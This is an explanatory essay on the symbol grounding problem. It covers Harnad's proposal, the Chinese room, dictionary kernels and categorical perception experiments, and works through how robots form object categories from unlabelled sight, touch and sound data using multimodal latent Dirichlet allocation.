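# The Symbol Grounding Problem and Whether Robots Can Learn Symbols from Unlabelled Sensory Data

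## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret the system. It belongs to cognitive science, artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named it in 1987 and gave it its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Textbooks still explain it in much the same terms. For example, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the word "chair", whose meaning for us draws on our experience with chairs.

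A program that answers questions about animals might store strings such as "a horse is a mammal" and "a mare is a female horse", along with rules for deriving new strings from old ones. When asked whether a mare is a mammal, it prints "yes". The program uses "horse" correctly, but nothing in it links the word to horses. It has no camera, and even if it had one, no part of the program would connect a picture of a horse with the word. If "horse" were replaced with "X17" throughout the memory and rules, the program would run exactly as before and derive the same strings, with "X17" in place of "horse". The change would matter only to a human reader, who knows what "horse" means but not "X17".

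### Symbol systems

The animal program is a small symbol system. Harnad put together a definition of that term from the theory of computation and from the writings of people who thought the mind was such a system. It has eight parts, which come to this in plain words:

1. There are physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and their shapes are arbitrary.
2. Explicit rules determine what happens to the tokens.
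3. The rules are themselves tokens, or strings of tokens.
4. The rules depend only on the shapes of the tokens, never on their meanings.
5. What the rules do is combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are basic and have no parts.
7. Others are strings built out of the basic ones.
8. People can interpret the whole system, rules and all, in a systematic way, for instance as standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

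"Shape" means any physical difference that a mechanism can react to, such as a voltage or a pen stroke. The definition of a symbol system is deliberately strict. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule appears nowhere inside it, and it has no parts that recombine into other rules. Harnad argued that calling such a device symbolic turns the word into a loose metaphor, no longer tied to the theory of computation.

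Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the earlier paper, used arithmetic to separate the eighth condition from meaning. The numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of things. A desk calculator turns "1 + 1" into "2" by rules about shapes, and we can read every step as a truth about numbers, which is why calculators are useful. But by condition four the rules operate only on the shapes, so our reading has no effect on what the machine does. The numerals in a running calculator, like numerals on a sheet of paper, have meaning only through the people who read them.

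The word "horse" in a book means horses because writers and readers take it to, so its meaning is *borrowed*. In a reader's thoughts, the same word seems to mean horses without anyone else interpreting it, and this meaning is *intrinsic*. Harnad asks how a symbol system could get intrinsic meaning.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many cognitive scientists would have said that a computer's symbols already had meaning. These symbolists, as Harnad called them, held that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking is symbol manipulation. Software does the same thing on any hardware that can run it. So if meaning in a brain consists in running the right program, a computer running that program has meaning too, and its symbols need no further grounding.

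### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known attack on that position. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he targeted programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to print the answer a person would give. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

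Searle's test was to imagine doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters. A third batch comes with further rules for handing certain characters back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the characters he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to the people outside, but he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while all he knows of the Chinese is which characters follow which.

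The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the argument roughly as follows. If the strong claim for AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese, so the strong claim is false. Rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) are not enough to produce meaning (semantics), however good the output.

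The most common objection is that Searle is only part of the system, and that perhaps the whole system, including the rule books and scratch paper, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Critics have not found this reply decisive, and some hold that a person who had memorised the rules would have a second mind that understood Chinese without the first being aware of it.

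Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees with the critics that nothing about the whole system follows from the ignorance of the man inside. But he thinks the argument still leaves the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese *given that* its central symbol manipulator does not. This seems the right thing to keep from the Chinese room. The grounding problem needs only the point that skilled handling of symbols by their shapes leaves open what, if anything, connects them to things such as hamburgers. It does not need Searle's further view that understanding depends on the particular causal powers of brains, or his claim that a camera and limbs would add nothing.

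The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more radical position and denies that intrinsic and borrowed meaning are two different kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we say people, animals or machines have thoughts *about* things because saying so helps us predict what they will do, and that no one has a more original kind of meaning than this. If Dennett is right, there is no intrinsic meaning for Searle in the room to lack. But a machine that can find the horse in the field still differs in practice from one that can only print sentences about it, and someone who rejects intrinsic meaning can still ask how to build the first.

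### The dictionary with no way out

In Harnad's own illustration, you have to learn Chinese using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. You look up the characters for "zebra" and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes". You look those up and find more characters, and so on, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. This illustration avoids the question of what it is like to be inside the system.

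In his first version, you are learning Chinese as a second language. This is very hard but perhaps not impossible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes with little more to go on. Those codebreakers supplied the meaning from what they already knew, which included a first language and a good deal about the world and about what an ancient people or an enemy government was likely to write down.

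In the second version, you are learning Chinese as a *first* language, so you start with no meanings. Harnad thought this was impossible, even with the whole of Chinese literature to study. Whether more text would help is now disputed, because language models learn from enormous libraries. A purely symbolic model of the mind is in this learner's position, because it must get all its meanings from relations among symbols, and those relations lead only to more symbols.

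In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out how much a reader would have to learn from outside real dictionaries to understand the rest of the words in them. They treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, then repeatedly removed every word that defined no other, until no more could be removed. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) shows the procedure on a toy dictionary. "Apple", "banana" and "tomato" go first. "Fruit", "red" and "yellow" then define no remaining word, so they go next, followed by "color" and "eatable". The words that remain form the kernel, and a reader who knew them could learn all the rest by look-up.

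In the four dictionaries that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed, the kernel made up between 7 and 12 per cent of the words. A learner needs only some of these. The words in the kernel define one another in circles, so a learner who knows none of the words in a circle cannot learn them from their definitions. Knowing one well-chosen word can break the circle. The smallest sets that break every circle contain about 1 per cent of the dictionary's words, or some 500 in a dictionary of 50,000. There are a huge number of these sets, so the network does not determine which words a learner must get from experience.

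The analysis behind these figures used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order, and nobody has shown that a person could learn a language from 500 words and a dictionary. Still, the result makes the problem look smaller. If a system has links to the world for a modest base of words and can combine them, it does not need a separate link for "zebra", "mare" and every other word. But it cannot get the links for that base by looking up definitions.

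### Connecting symbols "in the right way"

The symbolists replied that symbols do have to connect to the world, and that a symbol means horse when the system connects to horses "in the right way". This reply comes mainly from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but held that a computer with the right causal connections to its surroundings could have them. In his view, a man passing slips of paper in a room had the wrong kind of connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's position was that we don't know what the right kind is.

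Harnad did not deny that such a connection would ground the symbols, but he objected that the reply treats it as a detail, as though the real thinking went on in a symbol module and an engineer could plug in a camera afterwards. The shape a horse casts on the camera's lens changes endlessly as the horse turns, grazes and gallops, and many of those shapes are close to the ones that mules and donkeys cast. The system has to sort these shapes into horse and not-horse before it can attach the token "horse" to anything, and the token does not help it sort them. Harnad judged that connecting up with the world in the right way is nearly the same problem as explaining cognition. He remarked that if every defining word in the Chinese dictionary already had its connection, we would hardly need the words being defined.

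The two sides agree that symbols need a causal link to things, but disagree about how much of the mind's work that link accounts for. Harnad seems to have the stronger argument. He proposed starting from the senses, building the ability to sort things into categories, and using the names of those categories as the first symbols.

He also wrote that grounding is, strictly, a problem only for people who want to explain minds. An automated dictionary can be useful with borrowed meaning. But he suspected that ungrounded programs would perform worse for lack of grounding. He pointed to programs of the time that described a scene sensibly but, a few questions later, turned out to have no information that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

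### Two things called "symbol"

Some of the later disputes about grounding come from the word "symbol" itself. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), Luc Steels, an AI researcher who has run many experiments on how robots might develop language, proposed separating two senses of the word. A *c-symbol* is a symbol in the computer scientist's sense. In the programming language LISP, it is an address in memory that leads to a printable name and perhaps a value and other properties. An *m-symbol* is a meaning-oriented symbol that people use with one another, such as a word or the red of a stop sign. Steels wrote that mixing the two had caused "probably the greatest terminological confusion in the history of science".

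M-symbols have a structure that c-symbols lack. Steels followed the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing the sign (the word "ball"), the object (the physical ball) and the concept that relates them. He called a symbol *grounded* if there is also a method, such as a program that classifies camera images, for deciding whether the concept fits a given object. By this definition, some symbols, such as his examples "serendipity" and "holy water", will never be grounded through perception. M-symbols also depend on conventions, which vary between cultures. Red, for example, is associated with danger in Western countries and with joy in China.

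Harnad's problem was about c-symbols. His eight conditions describe tokens in a formal system, and he said he would consider no other sense. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it starts with c-symbols that a designer has laid down and then requires finding something to attach them to. A robot that is to live with people, the paper argues, has to cope with m-symbols, which no one designs and which keep changing. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues, 2018) adds that brains probably contain no strictly discrete tokens, only something more like patterns of activation or probabilities.

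The social part of this criticism is sound, because none of Harnad's eight conditions explains how a community comes to share a word. The other part is less serious than it may seem. Even if the state inside a robot is a pattern of activation and not a token, we can still ask what makes it about horses, and whether it would be about horses if no one interpreted it.

### Labels, clusters and bodies

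If words are linked to their objects through categories, either programmers must write those categories by hand or the machine must learn them. Programmers wrote them by hand at first, but Steels reports that researchers had more or less abandoned this method by the end of the 1970s because the procedures needed were too complicated and too dependent on context.

In *supervised learning*, a person provides the right answers. For example, the machine receives many images labelled "horse" and many without that label, and adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. It can become very good at this, but whoever labelled the images decided how to divide the world into horses and everything else. Steels therefore thought that supervised learning would never solve the grounding problem.

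In *unsupervised learning*, a machine looks for structure in data without being given right answers. The most familiar form is *clustering*. Say a robot photographs, squeezes and shakes a few dozen household objects and records each one as a list of numbers for colour, hardness and sound. Each list is a point in a space, and a clustering program groups points that lie close together. Soft toys may end up in one group and rattling plastic bottles in another, though no one has told the robot that there are toys or bottles. Taniguchi and colleagues built a research programme around unsupervised learning, which aims to have robots learn words and their meanings from raw sensory and motor data.

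All of this presupposes *embodiment*, which in discussions of grounding usually means having a body, with sensors to perceive the surroundings and motors to act on them. Engineers also use the word in a broader sense, saying that a machine embodies an algorithm when it physically carries it out, as any working computer does. A robot's body limits which categories it can find. A robot that can look at milk cartons but not lift them has no data that distinguish a full carton from an empty one.

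## How did Harnad propose to ground symbols?

In the 1990 paper, Harnad proposed building symbols from sensory input in stages. A system first forms copies of what reaches its sensors. It then learns which features of those copies distinguish a category, names the category, and finally combines names to describe further categories. Only the last stage produces a symbol system that could meet the eight conditions. The scheme is almost entirely about sensing because Harnad set motor skills aside, though he expected them to matter as much as perception.

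### Telling horses apart and calling them horses

People looking at horses can *discriminate* between them, which means judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different. They can also *identify* them, which means giving one response, usually an arbitrary one such as a name, to a whole class of inputs. Someone who has no idea what a horse is can still see that one of two horses in a field is larger and darker than the other. To identify an animal as a horse, a person needs some way of deciding whether it belongs to the category, but doesn't need a second animal for comparison.

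To explain discrimination, Harnad proposed *iconic representations*, or icons, which are internal analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on a sensory surface, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. *Category Induction and Representation* (Harnad, 1987), an earlier and longer version of the proposal, defined a copy as analogue to the extent that the physical process that made it could be reversed to recover the original. A photograph of a horse is more analogue than the word "horse" because it preserves much of the horse's shape and the word preserves none. To compare two horses, the system lays one icon over the other and measures the mismatch. This requires no inner observer to look at the icons, and no long-term memory, because both horses are in view or appear in quick succession.

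However, icons are not enough to identify a horse. Suppose a system kept an icon of every horse it had seen and called a new animal a horse whenever the match was close enough. A horse seen head-on may match a donkey seen head-on better than it matches a horse galloping past. The icons also blend continuously into one another, so nothing in the collection marks the boundary between horses and mules. Harnad allowed that icons might be enough in a world with clear gaps between all the categories anyone needed, but the real world doesn't have such gaps between all of them.

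Identification therefore needs a second kind of representation. A *categorical representation* is an icon filtered to keep only the features that reliably separate members of the category from non-members they could be confused with.

What counts as a reliable feature depends on the alternatives. In an example from Harnad's 1987 chapter, a machine sees only tidy pictures of trees and animals. It can sort them perfectly by counting limbs and calling anything with one or none a tree. The rule fails on a stork standing on one leg, a tree with a split trunk or a table. In another example, Russian mushroom pickers have learned that a certain edible mushroom has no spots and its poisonous double does. They emigrate to the United States, where a local toadstool has spots that wash off in the rain, so a mushroom without spots may now be deadly. The machine and the pickers had found features good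 enough for the cases they had met so far, not the essence of a category, and on this view the same is true of everyone who learns a category.

Both kinds of representation have a causal link to horses, but so does the image in a camera. Harnad did not think any of the three *meant* "horse".

### Where the features come from

Evolution could hardly have prepared us for every category we use, so we must learn most of these filters. Harnad suggested that a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, could learn them. The network receives an icon, produces a name, and then receives the correct name as feedback. Over many examples, it strengthens the connections from features that reliably go with the right name and weakens the others, until the features that still affect its output are roughly the categorical representation.

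Harnad's scheme is supervised learning, though he called it "bottom-up", which may suggest a robot that finds its categories unaided. The network in his 1990 paper learns from icons paired with their names and does no clustering. In his 1987 chapter, he explained why he wanted feedback by contrasting the instruction to sort things any way you like with the instruction to sort them until you get it right. People sorting any way they like will use whatever similarities they happen to notice, and those may not be the ones that separate mushrooms from toadstools.

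The feedback need not come from a teacher. Harnad (1996), in *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil*, pointed out that if you eat a toadstool, getting sick is enough for you to learn that you put it in the wrong category. Steels objected to supervised learning because whoever labels the examples has already divided up the world. That objection is weaker against a learner that gets its feedback from consequences, though a robot's designers would still have to decide what counts as getting sick. It applies fully to a network that learns from names, since someone has to supply them. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, accepted that exposure without feedback can be enough when categories are far apart, but not when the same things can be sorted in several ways, as newborn chicks can be by sex or by species.

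### From names to "zebra"

At this point, the system can produce "horse" when there is a horse in front of it, and "stripes" when there are stripes. Harnad did not consider these names grounded symbols yet, and called a set of them "an inert taxonomy". Saying "horse" in the presence of horses is only a reliable response, like a pigeon's peck at the right key. It does not mean "this is a horse", because the system has nothing that corresponds to "this", "a" or "is". Nor can the system use the name to say that something is *not* a horse, or that all horses are mammals. The names become symbols when the system can combine them by rules into propositions.

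His example of such a combination is:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Suppose a system has learned from experience to identify horses and stripes but has never encountered a zebra. It receives and stores the string of symbols "zebra = horse & stripes". When it first encounters a zebra, its horse filter responds to the animal's shape and its stripe filter responds to the coat. Both parts of the description hold, so the system identifies the animal as a zebra, with no training on zebras and no zebra filter. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" has *inherited* its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". He calls this third kind of representation, a string of names that describes membership of a category, a *symbolic representation*.

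The same definition was useless in the Chinese/Chinese dictionary because "horse" and "stripes" led only to more characters. Harnad's system connects these words to filters, and through the filters to animals. The name "horse" is still arbitrary, so replacing it with "X17" throughout would change nothing. But if the name were connected to the filter for mules instead, the system would start calling striped mules zebras. Harnad concluded that the symbols in such a system are constrained both by the rules about their own shapes and by the shapes of the icons and features to which they are attached.

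Harnad also needed a few logical words, such as "not", "and" and "all". He did not insist that "horse" itself is an elementary symbol, only that some set of names must be grounded directly in the senses. A definition can also describe something the system could never sense. His 1996 paper gives the example of a "Peekaboo Unicorn", a horse with one horn that vanishes without trace whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. We understand the phrase if we already understand "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the definition.

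The zebra example is simpler than most definitions would be. A horse under a striped blanket also satisfies "horse" and "stripes". To exclude it, the system would have to represent that the stripes are on the horse's coat, and joining the two names with "and" does not express that relation. Harnad could reply that all categories are provisional and that this one needs tightening, but the tighter definition would still have to express the relation.

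### Two tests and a concession

Harnad set two tests for whether such a system's symbols have meaning of their own. The formal test is whether the system meets the eight conditions for being a symbol system. The behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols stand for. If it passes both, he argued, its behaviour towards those things fixes what the symbols mean, so the meaning does not depend on an interpreter.

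Each test fails some systems that pass the other. The program that stored "a mare is a female horse" passes the formal test but cannot pick out a mare. A network that labels photographs of animals can pick out a mare but fails the formal test, because its labels do not combine into sentences.

The behavioural test covers only what the system's own symbols refer to. A robot with twenty words could pass the test as worded by handling a tabletop of objects well. Perhaps for this reason, Harnad attached his strongest claim to systems with human-scale capacities, a standard he elsewhere called the Total Turing Test. He conceded that even then there is no guarantee that the model has captured *subjective* meaning, though he thought it was as close as we could hope to get. In 1996, he said more bluntly that he had a theory of symbol grounding but not really a theory of meaning. His theory does not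 address whether it feels like anything to the robot to mean what it says.

### Vanishing intersections

The scheme assumes that there are features for the filters to find, which many philosophers and psychologists doubted. The patterns that horses cast on a retina vary widely. A side view may show four legs, a view over a stable door shows none, and a foal lying in long grass appears as a brown patch with ears. If we keep only what appears in *every* pattern, we may end up with nothing. This objection is known as *vanishing intersections*. Its best-known source is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that games share no single feature and only resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Fodor cited the objection to support the view that our concepts are innate.

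Harnad answered as an empiricist, someone who thinks we get our categories mainly from experience. He wrote that nobody had found the shared features because nobody had looked for them properly. Asking people how they recognise a horse is a poor way to find them, since people may not know, and learning networks were still too new for anyone to say what features the networks could find.

The argument in the 1996 paper is more direct. People and animals sort things correctly using what reaches their senses, so that input must contain some basis for the sorting. This holds even if concepts are innate, because an inborn horse detector also needs something to detect. Harnad allowed the basis to include either-or features, features that count only under certain conditions, probabilities, and the results of calculations such as correcting for the angle of view, so horses need not all share a visible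 part. We can learn words such as "good" or "true" through descriptions, as long as those descriptions eventually lead back to the senses.

Psychologists had also taken experiments by Eleanor Rosch and others as evidence that categories lack defining features. Harnad replied in 1987 that these experiments mostly measured how typical a member seemed and how quickly people classified it. People may hesitate over whether a penguin is a bird and still answer correctly every time, and a theory of categorization needs to explain how they get it right.

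The argument from success seems correct, but it proves less than the scheme needs. If features can take the form "either this or that", any finite pile of horse pictures has a shared feature, namely being one of the pictures in the pile. A system that used this feature would sort the pile perfectly but fail to recognise a horse in any new picture. The scheme needs a combination of features that a learner can find from a reasonable number of examples and that still works on new ones. In 1987, Harnad admitted that he had no method for finding such combinations. Networks trained on labelled photographs have since found them for horses, dogs and many other things we recognise by sight. The objection has therefore failed for these categories, but it still stands for "game", because what makes something a game may not be visible in a picture.

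### Categorical perception

If a filter changes how the system represents what it senses, learning a category should change how its members look. A known effect of this kind is *categorical perception*, in which a physical difference seems larger when it crosses a category boundary than when it falls within a category. A green and a blue look further apart than two greens separated by the same difference in wavelength. English speakers are better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than one "ba" from another that differs by just as much. With colours, the effect is largely inborn. Harnad proposed that it arises when categorical representations distort the icons, making those within a category more alike and those in different categories less alike.

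Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019), in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, looked for the effect in people learning a new category. They made black-and-white textures of two invented kinds, "Kalamites" and "Lakamites", which differed in tiny patterns scattered across the image. In their second experiment, 41 people saw 400 textures, pressed a key to say which kind each was, and were told immediately whether they were right. Before and after training, they rated from 1 to 9 how different the two textures in each of 40 pairs looked.

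Eighteen people learned the categories during training, and fifteen did not. After training, the learners rated pairs from different categories 1.80 points further apart than before. They rated pairs from the same category 0.43 points closer together, which could have been chance. Among those who did not learn, ratings rose by 0.78 points for pairs from different categories and 0.38 points for pairs from the same category, but neither change was statistically significant. The ratings were therefore good evidence that the categories had moved apart, but little evidence that members of the same category had moved closer together. An electrical response from the visual part of the brain, about a fifth of a second after a texture appeared, also changed in the learners but not in the others. This suggests that at least some of the effect was in perception, rather than the learners only rating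 textures as more different because they now had different names for them.

Differences within a category survive the distortion. *Moving away from deficiency models*, a review of work on speech, describes an experiment in which people heard sounds between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. The closer the sound was to "peach", the more they glanced at the peach, even when they then clicked on the beach. This is consistent with icons persisting alongside the filtered version.

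Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) simulated how the effect might come about in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*. They trained small networks on 12 lines of different lengths. Each network had three internal units, so it represented every line as a point inside a cube. It first learned to reproduce its input, without any information about categories, and the points spread out. It then learned, with feedback, to name four of the lines "short", four "medium" and four "long". In almost every case, points with the same name moved closer together and points with different names moved further apart.

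The form of the input made little difference to this result, but it greatly affected how well the networks named new lines. Some networks received a code that resembled the line, so a line of length four switched on roughly the first four input units. Others received an arbitrary code, in which the same line switched on only the fourth unit. Harnad and colleagues then taught networks the names of only the shortest and longest lines in each category. A network with the line-like code named the lines in between correctly, but one with the arbitrary code did not. This somewhat supports starting from icons, because a filter that works on a copy of a thing's shape can extend to new shapes. But the task only required finding two cut-off points on a scale of length, which is much easier than recognising a horse.

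Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, found the same stretching near category boundaries in much larger networks trained on photographs, with more of it in the deeper layers. They attribute this to a network's limited precision. A rough representation is enough well inside a category, where a small change in the input doesn't affect the right answer, but near the boundary the same change can switch the right answer from cat to dog. They showed mathematically that the best code for sorting is most sensitive where the probability of a category changes fastest, and this greater sensitivity at the boundary is categorical perception.

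Since the effect follows from efficient sorting, it is weak evidence of grounding. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found a similar stretching between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100 inside six language models, which have no senses. These boundaries come from the way we write numbers, with an extra digit at 10 and at 100. Some of the models showed the stretching even though they could not reliably classify numbers as one-digit or two-digit.

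Learning a category does not always produce the effect, either. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, gave a network 1,500 examples from two categories, first without labels and then with feedback, until it was right 99 per cent of the time. Each example was a list of features, only some of which depended on the category. When few did, the network needed feedback to separate the categories, but when most did, exposure alone had already separated them and feedback changed very little. Thériault and colleagues compare this to someone who has never seen a cat or a car and looks through hundreds of unlabelled pictures of both. By the end, that person only has to learn which group to call "cat".

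## How can a robot form categories from unlabelled sensory data?

A robot can form categories by converting what it sees, hears and feels into counts and looking for groups that explain why some counts tend to occur together. Unlike Harnad's network, which learned from sensory input paired with the correct names, this method doesn't need names, though the robot can treat any it is given as more data.

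*Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot* (Araki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that learned from 50 household objects, including soft toys, plastic bottles, spray cans, yarn and cookies. Its method, multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (MLDA), is worth following in detail because many later systems extend it or replace one of its parts.

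### From a bottle to three lists of counts

Suppose someone leaves a plastic bottle of water on a table. The robot has wheels, two arms and a 3D camera. It detects the bottle as something standing on a flat surface and checks whether it already knows the object. If not, it picks the bottle up and puts it on a small viewing table that it holds in its other hand. If it held the bottle up to the camera instead, its fingers would cover part of the bottle and might squash it. The robot then takes 36 images of the bottle from different angles.

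The robot then grasps the bottle five times. Its fingers close at a constant speed and stop when the resistance reaches a set level, while 162 sensors in the hand record the pressure. Finally, the robot shakes the bottle next to a microphone in the hand. The arm's motors also make noise, so the program discards any part of the recording quieter than a threshold. A soft toy should therefore leave almost no sound data.

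Images, pressure readings and sound have nothing obvious in common, so the program first reduces each of them to short lists of numbers called features:

- **Sight.** The program cuts the bottle out of each image and describes small patches of it by 128 numbers each. One image gives 300 to 400 patches, and the whole set gives between 10,000 and 15,000.
- **Touch.** The program fits a curve, p(t) = a × arctan(b(t + c)) + d, to the readings p of each sensor over time t. The number a is the level of pressure, and b reflects the time from first contact until the finger stops. The program keeps only these two, because they relate to hardness, and drops c, which depends on the object's size, and d, which is proportional to a. Each grasp gives 162 such pairs.
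- **Sound.** The program divides the recording into short frames and describes the sound in each by 13 numbers.

Next, the program replaces every feature with an entry from a *codebook*, a fixed list of typical features. It makes the visual codebook using *k-means*, which places 500 centres among the patch descriptions, assigns each patch to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. The codebook for sound has 50 entries and the one for touch has 15. The program then counts how often each entry occurs, so the bottle is represented by three lists of 500, 50 and 15 counts. One touch entry might stand for "pressure rises quickly to a high level", and a glass bottle would have a high count for it, unlike a soft toy.

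The counts do not record where on the object or the hand a feature occurred. This helps when the robot grips the bottle a little higher the second time, but it also means the counts cannot show that the cap is at the top. Later steps also cannot separate two textures that fall under the same codebook entry.

### Categories as hidden causes

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) was originally a method for sorting documents by topic. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. It assumes that each word was produced by picking a topic at random according to the document's mixture, then picking a word at random according to that topic's probabilities. People don't write this way, but the assumption makes it possible to infer the topics from the words. If "striker" and "penalty" keep turning up in the same documents, the simplest explanation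 is a topic that makes both likely.

As Taniguchi and colleagues explain in their 2015 survey, MLDA puts objects in the place of documents and categories in the place of topics. Codebook entries replace the words. Each category has a separate table of probabilities for each sense, so a category of bottles would have one table for the 500 visual entries, another for the 50 sounds and a third for the 15 kinds of touch. Nakamura, Nagai and Taniguchi (2017), in *SERKET*, set out the imaginary process that produces an object's data:

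1. Draw the object's mixture of categories, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1.
2. For each feature, draw a category from θ.
3. Draw a codebook entry from that category's table for the sense in question.

The robot observes only the entries from step 3 and has to infer the rest. All the senses share one θ, which links the sight of a bottle to its sound and feel.

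Araki and colleagues did the inference by *Gibbs sampling*. The program gives every feature of every object a category, which can be random at first. It then takes one feature, ignores the category it has, and draws a new one using the categories of all the other features. The probability of drawing category k is proportional to

(N_kj + α) × (N_mwk + π) / (N_mk + Wπ)

The terms are as follows, and all the counts leave out the feature being redrawn:

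- j is the object, m is the sense, and w is the codebook entry of the feature.
- N_kj is the number of features of object j, from all senses together, that currently have category k.
- N_mwk is the number of times that entry w of sense m has category k, across all objects.
- N_mk is the number of features of sense m that have category k, across all objects and entries.
- W is the number of entries in the codebook for sense m.
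- α and π are positive constants, and π has nothing to do with circles. They give a category some chance even when its counts are zero.

For example, take one touch feature of the bottle, with α = π = 1 and W = 15, and suppose there are only two categories. Six of the bottle's other features have category 1 and two have category 2. Across all objects, category 1 has ten touch features, of which eight are the same entry as this one. Category 2 also has ten, but only one is the same entry. The weights are:

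Category 1: (6 + 1) × (8 + 1) / (10 + 15) = 2.52

Category 2: (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) / (10 + 15) = 0.24

Category 1 therefore has a probability of 2.52 / 2.76, or about 91 per cent. The program draws at random with these odds, so it picks category 2 about one time in eleven. These unlikely draws can break up a bad grouping made early in the process.

The bracket (N_kj + α) makes a category more likely if the bottle's other features are already in it. The fraction makes a category more likely if this kind of touch is already common there. Over many rounds, features of the same object tend to end up in the same category, and so do objects with similar features. When the counts settle, the program estimates each category's share of the bottle as (N_kj + α) / (N_j + Kα), where N_j is the number of the bottle's features and K is the number of categories. If the touch feature in the example joins category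 1, that category's share is (7 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 73 per cent. The robot can then place the bottle in the category with the largest share.

N_kj adds up the feature counts from all the senses, so a sense with thousands of features can outweigh one with a few dozen, and someone has to decide how much each sense should count. In *Multimodal Hierarchical Dirichlet Process-based Active Perception*, Taniguchi, Takano and Yoshino (2015) used a humanoid robot that looked at, grasped, shook and hit objects. They resampled the counts so that each object had 100 visual features, 80 from shaking, 130 from hitting and 30 from grasping. They chose their constants by trial and error to make the robot's categories resemble people's.

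### Predicting one sense from another

Once it has categories, the robot can look at a new object and predict how it will feel. This is *cross-modal inference*. The rules of probability allow us to split the prediction up by category k:

P(hard | sight) = Σ P(hard | k, sight) × P(k | sight)

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. MLDA assumes that once we know the category, the object's appearance carries no further information about its hardness. So P(hard | k, sight) is just P(hard | k), and we get

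P(hard | sight) = Σ P(hard | k) × P(k | sight)

Suppose the robot has two equally common categories, bottles and soft toys. It sees an object whose visual features have a probability of 0.4 if it is a bottle and 0.1 if it is a soft toy. The probability that it is a bottle is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If bottles feel hard 90 per cent of the time and soft toys 10 per cent of the time, the probability that the object will feel hard is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. MLDA's calculation is longer because it treats each object as a mixture of categories. The robot keeps its category tables fixed, runs the sampler on the visual features alone to estimate θ, and averages over the result.

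The robot can also use such predictions to choose its next action. For each possible action, Taniguchi and colleagues' humanoid robot simulated the sensations that might follow, given what it had seen so far, and calculated how much they would narrow down the category on average. After looking at a metal cup, the robot was still unsure what it was. Shaking the cup was expected to help little, since it makes no sound when shaken. Hitting it was expected to help most, and the metallic sound allowed the robot to identify the category.

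The assumption that simplifies the sum is also its main weakness. Even if a thin-walled bottle looks different from a thick-walled one, the robot will predict the same hardness for both when both fall entirely into the category of bottles. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that real sensor data will not generally satisfy the assumption.

### Words as a fourth kind of data

Araki and colleagues asked volunteers to describe the objects, and a language program picked out the nouns and adjectives. The volunteers used 145 different words, so each object got a fourth list, with one count for each word. The sampling rule stays the same, with W = 145. If someone calls the bottle "hard" and says it contains "water", each word is a feature that needs a category, just like a pressure reading.

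The robot uses words as features of an object, alongside sights, sounds and pressures, whereas supervised learning would treat them as the correct answers. It has no information that "plastic bottle" names a kind of thing and "hard" does not, only that each tends to occur with certain other features. An object that nobody has described has no word counts, so its other features determine its category.

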